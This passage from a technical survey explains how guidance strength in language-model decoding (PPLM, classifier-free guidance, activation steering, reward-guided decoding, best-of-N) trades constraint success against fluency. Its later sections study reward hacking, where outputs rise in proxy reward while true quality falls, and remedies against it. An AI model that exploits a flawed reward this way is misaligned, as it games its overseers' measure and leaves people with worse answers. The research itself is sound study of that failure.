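All these numbers come from one small network decoded with beam search, which encourages repetitive and generic text even without guidance. See later wrote that beam search was perhaps not the best choice for chat and that the team hadn't tried sampling. She expected control to work even better on a larger pretrained model, but the experiment doesn't test that.

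*Lightweight Decoding Strategies for Increasing Specificity* (Gero, Kedzie and colleagues, 2021) offers some support for the milder half of the sweep. The researchers reweighted a language model's next-word probabilities by word frequency, without retraining the model, and human raters found the text more specific and only modestly less sensible.

All the features except those for repetition also score each word on its own, so the results may not carry over to a score for whole replies.

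Even within this chatbot, the same weight had different effects. A weight of 5 was mild for relatedness but would have been fairly strong for specificity, and the weight at which replies broke down varied from message to message. The team found its settings by hand, by chatting with the bots for many hours and paying other people to do the same.

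## Weight sweeps in later systems

Most of the word features in See and colleagues' chatbot didn't depend on the rest of the sentence, so a list of drinks could outscore a sentence about coffee. Later methods steer larger models with scores that do depend on the context, such as a classifier's rating of the text so far or the difference between two predictions. Like the bonus for rare words, these scores tend to help at low weights and do harm at high ones. The weights aren't comparable across methods because each method multiplies a different quantity.

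### Steering with a classifier's gradient

The main method in *Plug and Play Language Models*, PPLM, steers GPT-2 by changing the internal states that the model stores for earlier tokens. For each new token it works like this:

1. GPT-2 makes an ordinary prediction of the next token.
2. An attribute model, which is either a list of topic words or a small classifier, estimates how well the text fits the wanted topic or sentiment.
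3. PPLM calculates which change to the stored states would raise this estimate fastest (the gradient) and takes a small step in that direction. It repeats this three to ten times.
4. GPT-2 makes a new prediction from the altered states, and the decoder samples a token from it.

Each step adds to a running change ΔH:

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ

Here g is the gradient of log P(attribute), ‖g‖ is its length, and γ sets how strongly the method evens out differences in gradient length. The step size α acts as the guidance weight.

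With a word list, log P(attribute) is the log of the total probability GPT-2 gives to the listed words as the next token. It is highest when the model is certain to write a listed word at every step, but a normal passage about science needs only a few listed words. To reduce this mismatch, PPLM divides each gradient by the length of the longest one so far in the text, which makes the steps smaller where a listed word is less likely.

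The team tried nine step sizes on the opening "The potato" with a list of science words. These are some of the results, with one continuation per step size:

| Step size | What GPT-2 wrote |
|---|---|
| 0 | A description of a popular gluten-free snack |
| 0.001 | A passage on the potato as a food and medicinal plant |
| 0.02 | A report of a study on the gene behind the potato's taste |
| 0.04 | A claim that the potato has a structure called "an electron spin resonance" |
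| 0.05 | A question about eating potato chips in a laboratory, then "experiment" over and over |
| 0.1 | Half a sentence about scientists, then "experiment" over and over |

At a step size of 0.04, the text is grammatical but makes no scientific sense, since electron spin resonance is a way of studying materials. The apparent sharp threshold between 0.04 and 0.05 is probably an accident of the samples. In two other continuations of the same opening, 0.03 was enough to produce loops of "experiment" and "science". When PPLM stopped altering the states after the first 20 tokens, the first of these continued in full sentences.

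### PPLM's fluency safeguards

Without safeguards, the PPLM team warns, the text soon becomes unrealistic while still satisfying the attribute model. One safeguard adds a small KL penalty to the gradient. Another mixes the altered prediction p̃ with the original prediction p:

probability of w ∝ p̃(w)^m · p(w)^(1−m)

The team found that values of m between 0.8 and 0.95, which give the original prediction little weight, worked well. In an invented example, steering raises the probability of an odd word from one in a million to 0.9 and lowers that of a sensible word from 0.3 to 0.01. Without mixing, the odd word is 90 times as likely as the sensible one. With m at 0.9, it is still about 16 times as likely.

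PPLM can also draw ten texts, discard the repetitive ones and keep the one the attribute model scores highest. Human raters judged 90 texts per method for sentiment and rated fluency from 1 to 5.

| Method | Right sentiment | Fluency | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 19.3% | 3.54 | 42.1 |
| GPT-2, best of ten | 41.5% | 3.65 | 44.6 |
| PPLM | 39.6% | 2.79 | 41.8 |
| PPLM, best of ten | 73.7% | 3.29 | 46.6 |

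Steering lowered human-rated fluency by 0.75 points but hardly changed perplexity, so anyone relying on perplexity would have missed the decline. Choosing the best of ten unsteered texts improved sentiment about as much as steering did, with no loss of fluency.

That alternative works better when the base model already writes the wanted kind of text often. In the topic experiments, choosing from ten texts raised the share of on-topic texts only from 11.1% to 15.8%, while steering raised it to 46.9%. Fluency fell from 3.60 to 3.39, much less than in the sentiment experiments, perhaps because the topic experiments used three updates of 0.01 per token and the sentiment experiments used ten of 0.03.

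In the same tests, weighted decoding produced on-topic text 35.7% of the time, with a fluency score of 3.48. Guiding a model through its internal states can therefore work better than adding a bonus to listed words. It also led GPT-2 to use related words that weren't on the list, which the bonus can't directly encourage.

PPLM is slow because it has to compute gradients for every token. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) avoided this in *GeDi*, which uses a small language model trained on labelled text as the classifier. It multiplies the base model's probability for each word by a power of the classifier's probability:

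probability of w ∝ P(w | text) · P(attribute | text, w)^λ

As with the classifier that Yoshida and colleagues used, extra words do not raise the score, but a large weight still exaggerates small differences in ratings. At a weight of 10, the odds of choosing a word that the classifier rates at 0.9 over one it rates at 0.6 are multiplied by about 58.

*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) uses two small language models, one fine-tuned on wanted text and the other on unwanted text. With z for the base model's logits, it samples from

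z + λ · (z_wanted − z_unwanted)

Words that both small models like get no bonus, which protects ordinary function words better than a topic list does.

### Subtracting one prediction from another

Classifier-free guidance gets its two predictions from a single model. It runs the model with the prompt and without it, then exaggerates the difference that the prompt made:

score(w) = log P(w | prompt, text) + λ · [ log P(w | prompt, text) − log P(w | text) ]

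Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) applied this technique, which comes from image generation, to ordinary language models in *Stay on Topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*. They write the weight as γ = 1 + λ, so γ = 1 means no guidance. The formula resembles the one that Li, Galley and colleagues used in 2015 to discourage replies such as "I don't know", which also subtracted the reply's log-probability computed without the message.

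It also has a similar weakness. Suppose the prompt asks for advice on growing bulbs and the reply so far is "In autumn, plant". The probabilities below are invented. In the last four columns, each word's ratio is raised to the power of the weight, then multiplied by the word's probability.

| Word | With prompt | Without | Ratio | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flowers | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 1.5 |
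| tulips | 0.05 | 0.005 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 | 500 |
| Tulipa | 0.00001 | 0.0000001 | 100 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1,000 |

A weight of 1 puts "tulips" slightly ahead, which is an improvement on "flowers". At a weight of 4, the Latin name "Tulipa" is twice as likely as "tulips", although the model gave it almost no probability before guidance. Its advantage comes from a ratio of two tiny probabilities, which models estimate poorly. If its probability without the prompt were one in a million instead of one in ten million, "Tulipa" would be 5,000 times less likely than "tulips" at the same weight.

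Contrastive decoding, introduced by Li, Holtzman and colleagues, subtracts a weaker model's log-probabilities from those of a stronger one. To guard against such words, it considers only words that the stronger model gives at least a set fraction of its top word's probability. A cutoff of one tenth would keep "tulips" in this example and remove "Tulipa". The cutoff also removes unusual words that would have been good choices, so it limits how far the guidance can change the text.

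### Guidance in masked diffusion models

A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, in no fixed order. Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, ran classifier-free guidance on LLaDA, a model of this kind, with 13 sorts of constraint and 200 prompts for each. They tried nine weights from 0 to 4 and recorded how often the output met the constraint. On seven of the tasks they also measured perplexity. These are the results for three of them:

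| Weight | Length: met | Perplexity | Sentiment: met | Perplexity | Ten keywords: met | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 255 | 59% | 84 | 38% | 40 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 121 | 67% | 31 | 64% | 32 |
| 1 | 79% | 125 | 65% | 36 | 69% | 37 |
| 2 | 81% | 257 | 64% | 53 | 73% | 51 |
| 4 | 57% | 1,364 | 58% | 132 | 63% | 128 |

On all seven tasks, perplexity was lowest at a weight of 0.5, where it was also lower than with no guidance. At a weight of 4, it was 3.6 to 11.2 times that minimum. Mild guidance may therefore make text more fluent, perhaps because following the prompt more closely narrows the choice of words. But the experiments with repeated passages showed that lower perplexity can also mean duller text.

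The best weight for the constraint was sometimes higher than the best weight for perplexity. With ten keywords, success peaked at a weight of 2, where perplexity had already risen from 32 to 51. With a ban on commas, success kept rising until a weight of 3.5 and was still 88% at 4. Broken text can easily avoid commas, so that figure is weak evidence that the replies were any good. Zhou and colleagues make the same point about avoidance rules in another of their experiments.

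The effect of guidance also varied widely between prompts, which the averages don't show. Across all 13 tasks, guidance improved success on 62% of prompts and harmed it on 9%, while another 23% did well without it. The shares were almost the same for a second model, Dream-7B.

Zhou and colleagues derive a condition for when guidance helps. For a small weight λ, one guided step changes the chance of eventually meeting the constraint by about

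λ · Cov(δ, q)

Here δ is the difference between the model's logits with and without the prompt for each possible next state, and q is the chance that the unguided model would go on to meet the constraint from that state. The covariance is positive when guidance favours states that are more likely to lead to success. For a yes-or-no constraint, q is the look-ahead term that weighted decoding leaves out, so classifier-free guidance helps to the extent that δ happens to resemble q. The formula is an approximation for weights near zero and can't predict where a large weight will break the text.

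### Guidance from an earlier pass

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it chooses a token. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, used the prediction after the first pass as the weak one and the prediction after the last pass as the strong one:

z′ = z_last + λ · (z_last − z_first)

One multiple-choice question asked which natural disaster leaves a narrow path of destruction through a forest. After the last pass, the model Ouro-1.4B scored "an earthquake" less than 0.01 higher than "a tornado". The score for "a tornado" had risen faster between the passes, so a weight of 0.5 moved it into first place. Liu and colleagues found that most of the gain came from close decisions like this one.

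On the contest problems in AIME 2024, a fixed weight raised a larger Ouro model's accuracy from 61.9% to 70.6%, and an adaptive weight raised it to 73.3%. The useful range for written answers was narrow, roughly 0.2 to 0.3. At a weight of 0.8, Ouro-1.4B lost 8 points of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 10 points on the programming test HumanEval. At 1.0, it lost 20 points on GSM8K and 22 on HumanEval.

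Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was much less sensitive to the guidance weight. It peaked at a weight of around 0.5 and stayed above the unguided model's over a wide range. In these tests, the model only scores answers it is given, whereas when it writes a solution, each token it chooses becomes part of the context for the next. Liu and colleagues attribute the steep losses on written solutions to errors that build up in this way. Their result is good evidence for the earlier suggestion that odd words make later words worse, though the two kinds of test also differ in difficulty.

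Even without this feedback, too large a weight can help less than a smaller one. On the 20% of ARC-Challenge science questions where Ouro-1.4B was least confident, a weight of 0.5 gained 6.4 points, while a weight of 1 gained only 3.9. The larger weight changed more answers, including some that the smaller weight had got right.

A weight of 1 was harmless or helpful in most of the masked diffusion tests, which used nearly the same formula. The difference may come from the predictions being subtracted. The gap between Ouro-1.4B's first and last predictions was 0.71 bits, on a measure that can't exceed 1. Guidance multiplies that gap, so even a small weight can move the prediction a long way. Using the third pass as the weak prediction reduced the gap to 0.013 bits but also removed most of the benefit.

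A wrong answer in good English would also lower GSM8K accuracy, so these figures don't measure how often the text became repetitive or nonsensical.

### Adding a vector to the internal states

Activation steering also changes internal states, but it uses a fixed direction and needs no gradients during generation. Researchers run the model on prompts that bring out a trait and on neutral or opposite prompts, record its internal states, and subtract one average from the other. They then add the resulting vector v to the state h at a chosen layer for each token:

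h′ = h + α · v

The coefficient α is the guidance weight. Zhang and colleagues used a vector of this kind, with the sign reversed, to correct repetition in diffusion models.

The usual explanation for breakdown is that a large coefficient pushes the state off-distribution. Suppose a state has length 10 and the vector has length 2 and points at right angles to it. With a coefficient of 1, the new state has length 10.2 and its direction changes by 11 degrees. With a coefficient of 10, the length is 22.4 and the direction changes by 63 degrees. The later layers may never have received such a state in training, so there is no reason to expect sensible predictions from them.

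In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from double spacing to imitating Marie Curie. They tried coefficients from 1 to 20 and had GPT-4.1 score each reply from 0 to 100 for the behaviour, coherence and relevance to the question. Coherence and relevance fell steadily as the coefficient rose and were close to zero at the top of the range. For most behaviours, the behaviour score rose at first, peaked at a low or moderate coefficient and then fell. The exceptions were mostly formatting behaviours.

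This is over-steering, because even the wanted trait becomes weaker. A model can't express a personality in text that no longer makes sense. An exact tilt could not lower the average of its own score, but adding a vector isn't an exact tilt, and GPT-4.1, which judged the finished replies, played no part in the steering.

Across all trials, steered replies averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 when the researchers asked for the behaviour in the prompt. Relevance averaged 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. These averages mix several conditions, so a well-chosen coefficient would probably score above 49.3 for coherence.

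The comparison between kinds of behaviour is harder to trust. Bas and Novak report that steering scored slightly higher than prompting on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 for prompted Llama) and much lower on public figures (51.4 against 89.1). They conclude that steering can change a model's manner but can't supply facts about a person. Yet personality traits peaked lower than personas such as pirates in their coefficient sweep and scored higher than those personas in the overall averages.

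### Amplifying a trait and suppressing it

If unfamiliar states cause the damage, steering towards unusual behaviour should do more harm than steering towards normal behaviour. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi et al., 2026) compared the two by amplifying and suppressing six personas, including "evil", "humorous" and "loser", in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both directions eventually reduced coherence, but for every persona in both models, amplification did so at smaller coefficients and more steeply than suppression.

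The asymmetry fits the off-distribution explanation but doesn't establish it, because it isn't a measure of how unfamiliar the internal states were. Hallucinations also lower the coherence score. One of the six personas was a tendency to make things up, so amplifying it would lower the score even if the text stayed readable.

Standard tests showed little of the damage. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at coefficients where the written replies had become incoherent. A multiple-choice answer takes only a token or so, so errors have little room to build up. Scores on an instruction-following test fell, but only after coherence had.

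Perplexity was also a poor guide to coherence. In Qwen it worsened by a similar amount in both directions, although coherence fell faster in one. In Llama it followed coherence more closely. GPT-4.1-mini scored the coherence, and Izawa and colleagues found its ratings consistent with human ones. Its ratings are therefore probably more reliable than perplexity when the two differ on steered text, though it can still rate an exaggerated persona as a successful one.

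### Limiting the damage

Norm preservation rescales the altered state to its original length. In the example above, it would bring the length back from 22.4 to 10, but the direction would still be 63 degrees off. Rescaling does keep the state in proportion to what later layers add, which would have little effect on an overlong state. But in Ouro, the final step before the output layer discards the state's length, so a change made there acts only through direction, and rescaling would make no difference.

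A more thorough repair would move the altered state back towards states that occur in ordinary text. In principle, a generative model trained on such states could do this. It would have to keep the part of the change that produces the trait and undo the rest. Too strong a correction would cancel the steering.

Izawa and colleagues instead steer a much smaller part of the network. They suspect that a vector taken from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, also picks up information unrelated to the persona, so a large coefficient would amplify that noise along with the trait. They looked for the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) whose output contributed most to the persona vector, and found three in a single layer of each model. In their comparison, steering only these heads amplified the persona with less loss of coherence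 than steering the residual stream.

Bas and Novak found that when they built a vector from more examples, they could use larger coefficients before the model's replies collapsed. This fits the noise explanation, because averaging over more examples removes some of the accidental differences between the prompts. A cleaner vector would still push the state off-distribution if the coefficient were large enough, so both explanations may be right.

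Other safeguards apply less guidance where the model doesn't need it. Liu and colleagues set the weight at each token from the gap between the two most probable candidates:

λ = λ_max · [ 1 − (p₁ − p₂) ]

If those candidates have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.02, the token gets 7% of the maximum weight. If they have 0.40 and 0.35, it gets 95%. The rule therefore barely changes confident predictions, including those for most of the tokens that hold a sentence together. With this rule, accuracy gains persisted at maximum weights between 0.5 and 1.0, where a fixed weight was too strong. The rule can't help when the base model is confident in a wrong prediction.

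Guidance can also stop partway through a text, as it did in PPLM's potato example. Zhou and colleagues looked for the earliest point at which they could switch guidance off without making the constraint much less likely to hold. On typical prompts with such a point, it came 16% to 42% of the way through, depending on the task, when many positions were still blank. In the main test, which kept guidance on for prompts without such a point, switching off never lowered a task's success rate by more than 2.4 points. On the sentiment task it raised the rate from 67% to 71%, so the later guidance had been lowering it. In new runs on 905 prompts that had a switch point, switching off gave a success rate of 82%, compared with 93% under full guidance, although perplexity fell from 123 to 85. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of that gap to selection rather than the loss of guidance, since they had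 picked these prompts because switching off had worked on them before.

Finding the switch point took 48 trial continuations at each of seven points for every prompt, which is far too slow for everyday use. A predictor based on the model's confidence worked nearly as well on the kinds of constraint it had seen in training, but did no better than chance on a new kind.

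## Reward models as guides

Most of the guides described so far aim at one property, such as a topic, a tone or a persona. Chatbot developers usually want replies that are good in general, which no word list can define. They therefore train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which replies people prefer, and use its score to guide the language model. Guiding too strongly toward a high score can make replies worse in more than one way, sometimes without making them repetitive or nonsensical.

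### From comparisons to a score

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this procedure for summaries of Reddit posts:

1. Collect several summaries of each post, some from different versions of the model and one from the original dataset. Show people pairs of summaries and ask which is better.
2. Train the reward model to predict the log odds that people will choose a given summary over its rival.
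3. Train the language model, by reinforcement learning, to write summaries that get a high score.

If r is the score, the predicted chance that people prefer summary A to summary B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

A response that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred. Only differences between scores matter, so a score of 6 means nothing by itself, and scores from two reward models aren't comparable. The score also has no upper limit, whereas a classifier's log-probability can't exceed zero.

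Reward models make a lot of mistakes. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) trained one on 112,000 comparisons of chatbot replies. In 74.58% of new pairs, it picked the reply that people had preferred. Some of its mistakes probably reflect disagreement between people. The comparisons also cover only the kinds of reply that people saw, so the training doesn't determine how the model scores very strange text.

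Developers use the score in three main ways:

- Reward-guided decoding adds the weighted score to the base model's score for each candidate token.
- Best-of-N selection draws N complete replies from the base model and returns the one with the highest score. A larger N has a similar effect to a larger guidance weight.
- Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, usually with a penalty on its KL divergence from the original.

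All three can be seen as approximations to the tilted distribution, but they fail differently.

### Proxy and gold rewards

To find out when a reward stops being a good guide, researchers need an independent measure of quality at every guidance strength, and human ratings are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled the better reply in each comparison, and a second reward model, the proxy, learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised the proxy score and tracked the gold score. This costs less than human ratings, but it can't detect faults that the gold model misses.

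As optimisation continues, the gold score rises and then falls. For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve is

R(d) = d · (α − β log d)

where R is the change in gold score and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and how much data it learned from. Best-of-N has a curve of its own.

The curve peaks where its slope, α − β log d − β, is zero, which gives d = exp(α/β − 1). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5:

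| KL divergence | d | Change in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

Most of the gain comes early. Whatever the values of the constants, the gain has fallen back to zero by the time the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

Gao and colleagues found that larger language models got better gold scores but gained less from optimisation. They over-optimised about as much as smaller models, and their gold scores peaked at a similar KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to reach the peak and to pass it, so KL divergence isn't a reliable way to compare the amount of optimisation between methods.

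At a given divergence, the widely used KL penalty let the model reach a higher proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. In this setup, the penalty presumably helped by keeping the model close to where it started, which stopping training earlier would also have done.

The same curve describes methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers training directly on human comparisons and uses GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The curve fitted those judgments with half the error of a quadratic. Correcting for reply length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse, so a bias towards long replies can't be the whole cause.

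### Scoring every token

ARGS is a reward-guided decoder that leaves the language model unchanged. At each step, it takes the k tokens that the base model considers most probable, appends each one to the text so far, and has the reward model score the result. It then picks the token v with the highest value of

base model's score for v + w · r(text so far, v)

where w is the guidance weight.

Restricting the choice to the k most probable tokens is a useful safeguard. With k set to 10, the model cannot choose a token outside the ten most probable, however large the weight. But the safeguard is weakest where the text is most predictable. After "the United States of", the nine candidates other than "America" are bad choices, and a large weight could still promote one of them.

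Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on requests to a chatbot, using a LLaMA-7B model fine-tuned on replies that people had preferred. They measured diversity by how little a reply repeats its own two-, three- and four-word sequences, and coherence by how close the reply is in meaning to the prompt.

| Decoder | Reward | Diversity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5.73 | 0.619 | 0.544 |
| Top-k sampling | 5.48 | 0.783 | 0.551 |
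| ARGS, choosing the best token | 6.87 | 0.670 | 0.526 |
| ARGS, sampling | 6.56 | 0.772 | 0.525 |

The team used a weight of 1.5 for these results because it gave the highest average reward on separate data. As the weight increased, reward rose to a peak and then declined. At weights of 0.5 and 1, coherence was close to that of greedy decoding, but it got worse when the weight was too large. Diversity was generally better than under greedy decoding, so counting repeated phrases would not have revealed the drop in coherence.

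GPT-4 judged ARGS at least as good as greedy decoding in 64% of comparisons and at least as good as top-k sampling in 54%. Because ties count as successes, two equally good decoders would each score above 50%, so ARGS's advantage over top-k sampling may be very small or absent.

Some ARGS replies are repetitive even at the recommended weight. When asked about winter gloves, the model recommended leather and then wrote seven sentences in a row beginning "They are also", two of which called the gloves "very durable". When asked how to teach a child addition, it wrote five sentences that began "I think the best way to", each reusing an idea from the one before. Still, with greedy decoding, the model answered the glove question only by saying that it didn't understand, so the reward model did help.

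Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high weight favours short-term reward at the expense of the reply as a whole. This is plausible, because the reward model learned from complete replies and ARGS gives it unfinished ones. A partial sentence can score well and still be hard to continue. Like weighted decoding, ARGS leaves out the term that estimates what will follow.

Controlled decoding tries to supply that estimate by training another network to predict, from a partial reply, the reward that the finished reply will get. Wang and colleagues, in their paper on reward shaping, found that this worked with Qwen3-8B but not with Llama 3 8B. With one reward model, Llama's average reward dropped quickly even with weak guidance. With another, it rose by only 0.06 at best, and doubling the training data didn't help. They suggest that the predictor failed to generalise to new prompts.

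### When the reward falls and when only quality falls

Too much guidance can lead to two different problems, which Wang and colleagues call over-steering and reward hacking. In over-steering, the decoder moves so far from the base model that the text degenerates and the reward drops. In reward hacking, also called reward over-optimisation, the reward rises while judged quality falls.

Over-steering means that guidance lowers the average score it is meant to raise. An exact tilt can't do this, so the cause must be the decoder's approximation of the tilt, such as scoring unfinished text. Over-optimisation can happen even under an exact tilt, because the score is an imperfect measure of quality.

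To test for over-optimisation, Wang and colleagues ran ARGS on Qwen3-8B with guidance weights of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The model answered 1,000 prompts, and GPT-4 compared 300 of the answers with unguided ones. They found no sign of over-optimisation at 0.5. At higher weights, the average reward rose, but the share of answers that GPT-4 judged at least as good as the unguided ones fell below 40%.

This differs from the result with LLaMA-7B, where the reward itself eventually fell. The two experiments used different reward models, so a weight of 2 may be much milder in one than in the other. A wider sweep on Qwen might have shown quality falling first and the reward later.

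The team then capped the reward for each token at 5 in one version and at 2 in another. Both caps lowered the average reward but improved GPT-4's verdicts at the higher weights. With the cap at 2, over-optimisation did not appear at any weight tested.

An invented example shows why capping the reward helps. Suppose a sensible token has a log-probability of −0.5 and a reward of 3, and an odd one has a log-probability of −5 and a reward of 7. With a reward weight of 2, the sensible token totals 5.5 and the odd one 9, so the decoder picks the odd one. Capping the reward at 5 lowers the odd token's total to 5, just below the sensible token's. With a cap of 2, both tokens get the same reward, so the base model's probabilities determine the choice.

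That last case also shows the drawback of a cap, which removes the difference between a good option and a better one. On a set of Reddit-style questions, capping changed the average reward under ARGS from 3.26 to 3.29, but lowered it under controlled decoding from 3.10 to 2.96, close to the unguided model's 2.95.

Wang and colleagues propose a bounded reward that rises steeply around a threshold, so replies scoring well above it get nearly the full reward and those well below it get almost none. The threshold differs from prompt to prompt, and in theory it should equal the average score that the guided model achieves. On the same questions, using the bounded reward raised the average reward to 3.40 under ARGS and 3.37 under controlled decoding. GPT-4 rated the resulting replies at least as good as those from the ordinary reward in 59% to 75% of comparisons, depending on the model, data and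 decoder.

### Best-of-N and the winner's curse

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies an idea from economics, the winner's curse, to best-of-N. In an auction, the winning bid often comes from the person who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, as the number of candidates in best-of-N grows, the top-scoring reply is more likely to be one that the reward model has overrated.

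Reward models often disagree on which reply is best. Wang and colleagues had two of them rank ten Qwen replies to each prompt. The two disagreed on 40.3% of reply pairs and chose the same top reply for only 19.7% of prompts, compared with 10% by chance. Another pair of reward models agreed on the top reply for 35.7% of prompts.

Suppose a reward model ranks replies from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Each reply's true quality equals its rank, except that the top 5% are worthless replies that the model overrates. If we sample N replies independently and keep the highest-ranked one, the chance that it comes from that 5% is 1 − 0.95ᴺ.

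| N | Chance of a worthless winner | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.62 |
| 16 | 56% | 0.39 |
| 64 | 96% | 0.04 |

A reward model that judges 95% of replies correctly becomes almost useless in best-of-N sampling at N = 64, because the highest-scoring reply keeps coming from the 5% it misjudges.

Khalaf and colleagues ran a milder version of this experiment. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and built a proxy that matched the true reward except at the top, where higher proxy scores meant lower true ones. Even when this affected only the top 5%, ordinary best-of-N did worse from about 50 samples onwards than a softer version with a well-chosen setting, which got about 10% more true reward. In a second experiment, they trained small proxies on a gold model's choices, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. With some proxies, stronger selection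 helped at first and then did harm. Others matched the gold model so poorly that ignoring them worked best.

The softer version is soft best-of-N. It picks one of the N candidates at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ · r), so λ = 0 ignores the reward and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N. The best λ is the one at which

Cov(true quality, proxy rank) = 0

among the selected replies. Below that value, replies that the proxy ranks higher still tend to be better, so pushing harder helps. Above it, they tend to be worse. Zhou and colleagues' condition for classifier-free guidance has the same form.

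The HedgeTune algorithm finds this point, or the best N for ordinary best-of-N, from a sample of replies with both proxy and true scores. It needs the true scores only once, for calibration, and they could come from a stronger but slower judge. It doesn't work without a trustworthy judge.

The algorithm relies on a theorem that, as N grows, average true quality only rises, only falls, or has a single turning point. Khalaf and colleagues state this for any bounded measure of quality, which seems too general. Suppose quality is 1 for replies between the 70th and 90th percentiles of the proxy score or above the 99.9th, and 0 otherwise. Average quality is then 0.43 at N = 5, 0.05 at N = 45 and 0.63 at N = 1,000. Because the average rises, falls and rises again, a search for a single turning point could settle on the worst N instead of the best. Real reward models may rarely behave like this,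 but plotting the whole curve would be a sensible check.

### Evidence from mathematics problems

A program can check the answers to mathematics problems, so testing on them doesn't require a gold model or GPT-4. In *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on 200 school problems from GSM8K and 200 competition problems from MATH, using a small Llama model with one billion parameters.

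| Method | GSM8K reward | GSM8K accuracy | MATH reward | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | −1.44 | 32.0% | 6.19 | 27.5% |
| Best of 8 | −1.22 | 42.5% | 4.84 | 19.5% |
| Best of 64 | 1.78 | 57.0% | 7.41 | 16.0% |
| ARGS | −4.28 | 20.0% | −2.33 | 7.0% |

On MATH, best-of-64 has a higher reward than the unguided model but much lower accuracy, which looks like over-optimisation. On GSM8K, the same reward model made best-of-64 far more accurate, so a reward can be a good guide for easy problems and a bad one for hard ones. ARGS lowers reward and accuracy on both sets, which looks like over-steering.

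The MATH comparison has a flaw, though. Best-of-8 got a lower average reward than the unguided model, but the best of eight draws should score higher than a single draw if both are sampled the same way. The unguided answers probably came from a different decoding setting, which may explain some of the lost accuracy. Between 8 and 64 candidates, where the setting was presumably the same, accuracy fell by only 3.5 points, or seven problems.

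*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) provides stronger evidence. In tests with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on GSM8K rose to 79.3% as the number of candidates per problem increased, then fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates, the most tested.

Their remedy is to distrust the score of any reply that looks unusual to the reward model. It works like this:

1. Generate ordinary replies to training problems and record the reward model's internal features for each one.
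2. Train a small network to predict those features. It becomes accurate on typical replies and stays inaccurate on strange ones.
3. For each new candidate, measure the prediction error and subtract a multiple of it from the reward.
4. Return the candidate with the highest corrected score.

Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of caution pessimism. The team trained the small network only on GSM8K problems, then also tested it on MATH-500 (competition problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks). Each cell gives peak accuracy, followed by accuracy with 512 candidates.

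| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward and pessimism | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Pessimism alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Pessimism removed most of the decline on GSM8K, but only when the penalty was fairly strong. When the penalty made up a fifth of the combined score, accuracy with 512 candidates was only 72.5%.

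Most surprisingly, ignoring the reward and returning the most typical reply (bottom row) beat the reward model on all three sets and the combination on two of them. Minimum Bayes risk decoding works for a similar reason, since it also favours a reply that resembles the others. Typical replies are a safe choice when a problem has one right answer that the model often finds. For a story or a joke, the same penalty might select the blandest candidate, but these experiments don't cover such tasks.

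### Why best-of-N stays readable

Best-of-N can choose a wrong or evasive answer, but it rarely returns repetition like "sea sea sea". As in reranking, the reward score is used only to choose between finished replies, and in best-of-N every reply is an ordinary sample from the base model. If the base model writes gibberish once in a million replies, the chance that 512 candidates include any is about 1 in 2,000, however much the reward model overrates gibberish.

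The KL divergence is limited too. If no two replies tie, it equals

log N − (N − 1)/N

which is 3.2 for 64 candidates and 5.2 for 512. Reaching the divergence of 20 at which the invented reinforcement-learning curve peaked would take more than a billion candidates. A decoder that intervenes at every token has no such limit. If it merely doubles the probability of each chosen token, a fifty-token reply becomes about 10¹⁵ times as likely as it was under the base model. Token-level guidance can therefore produce texts that nobody would ever see in ordinary samples.

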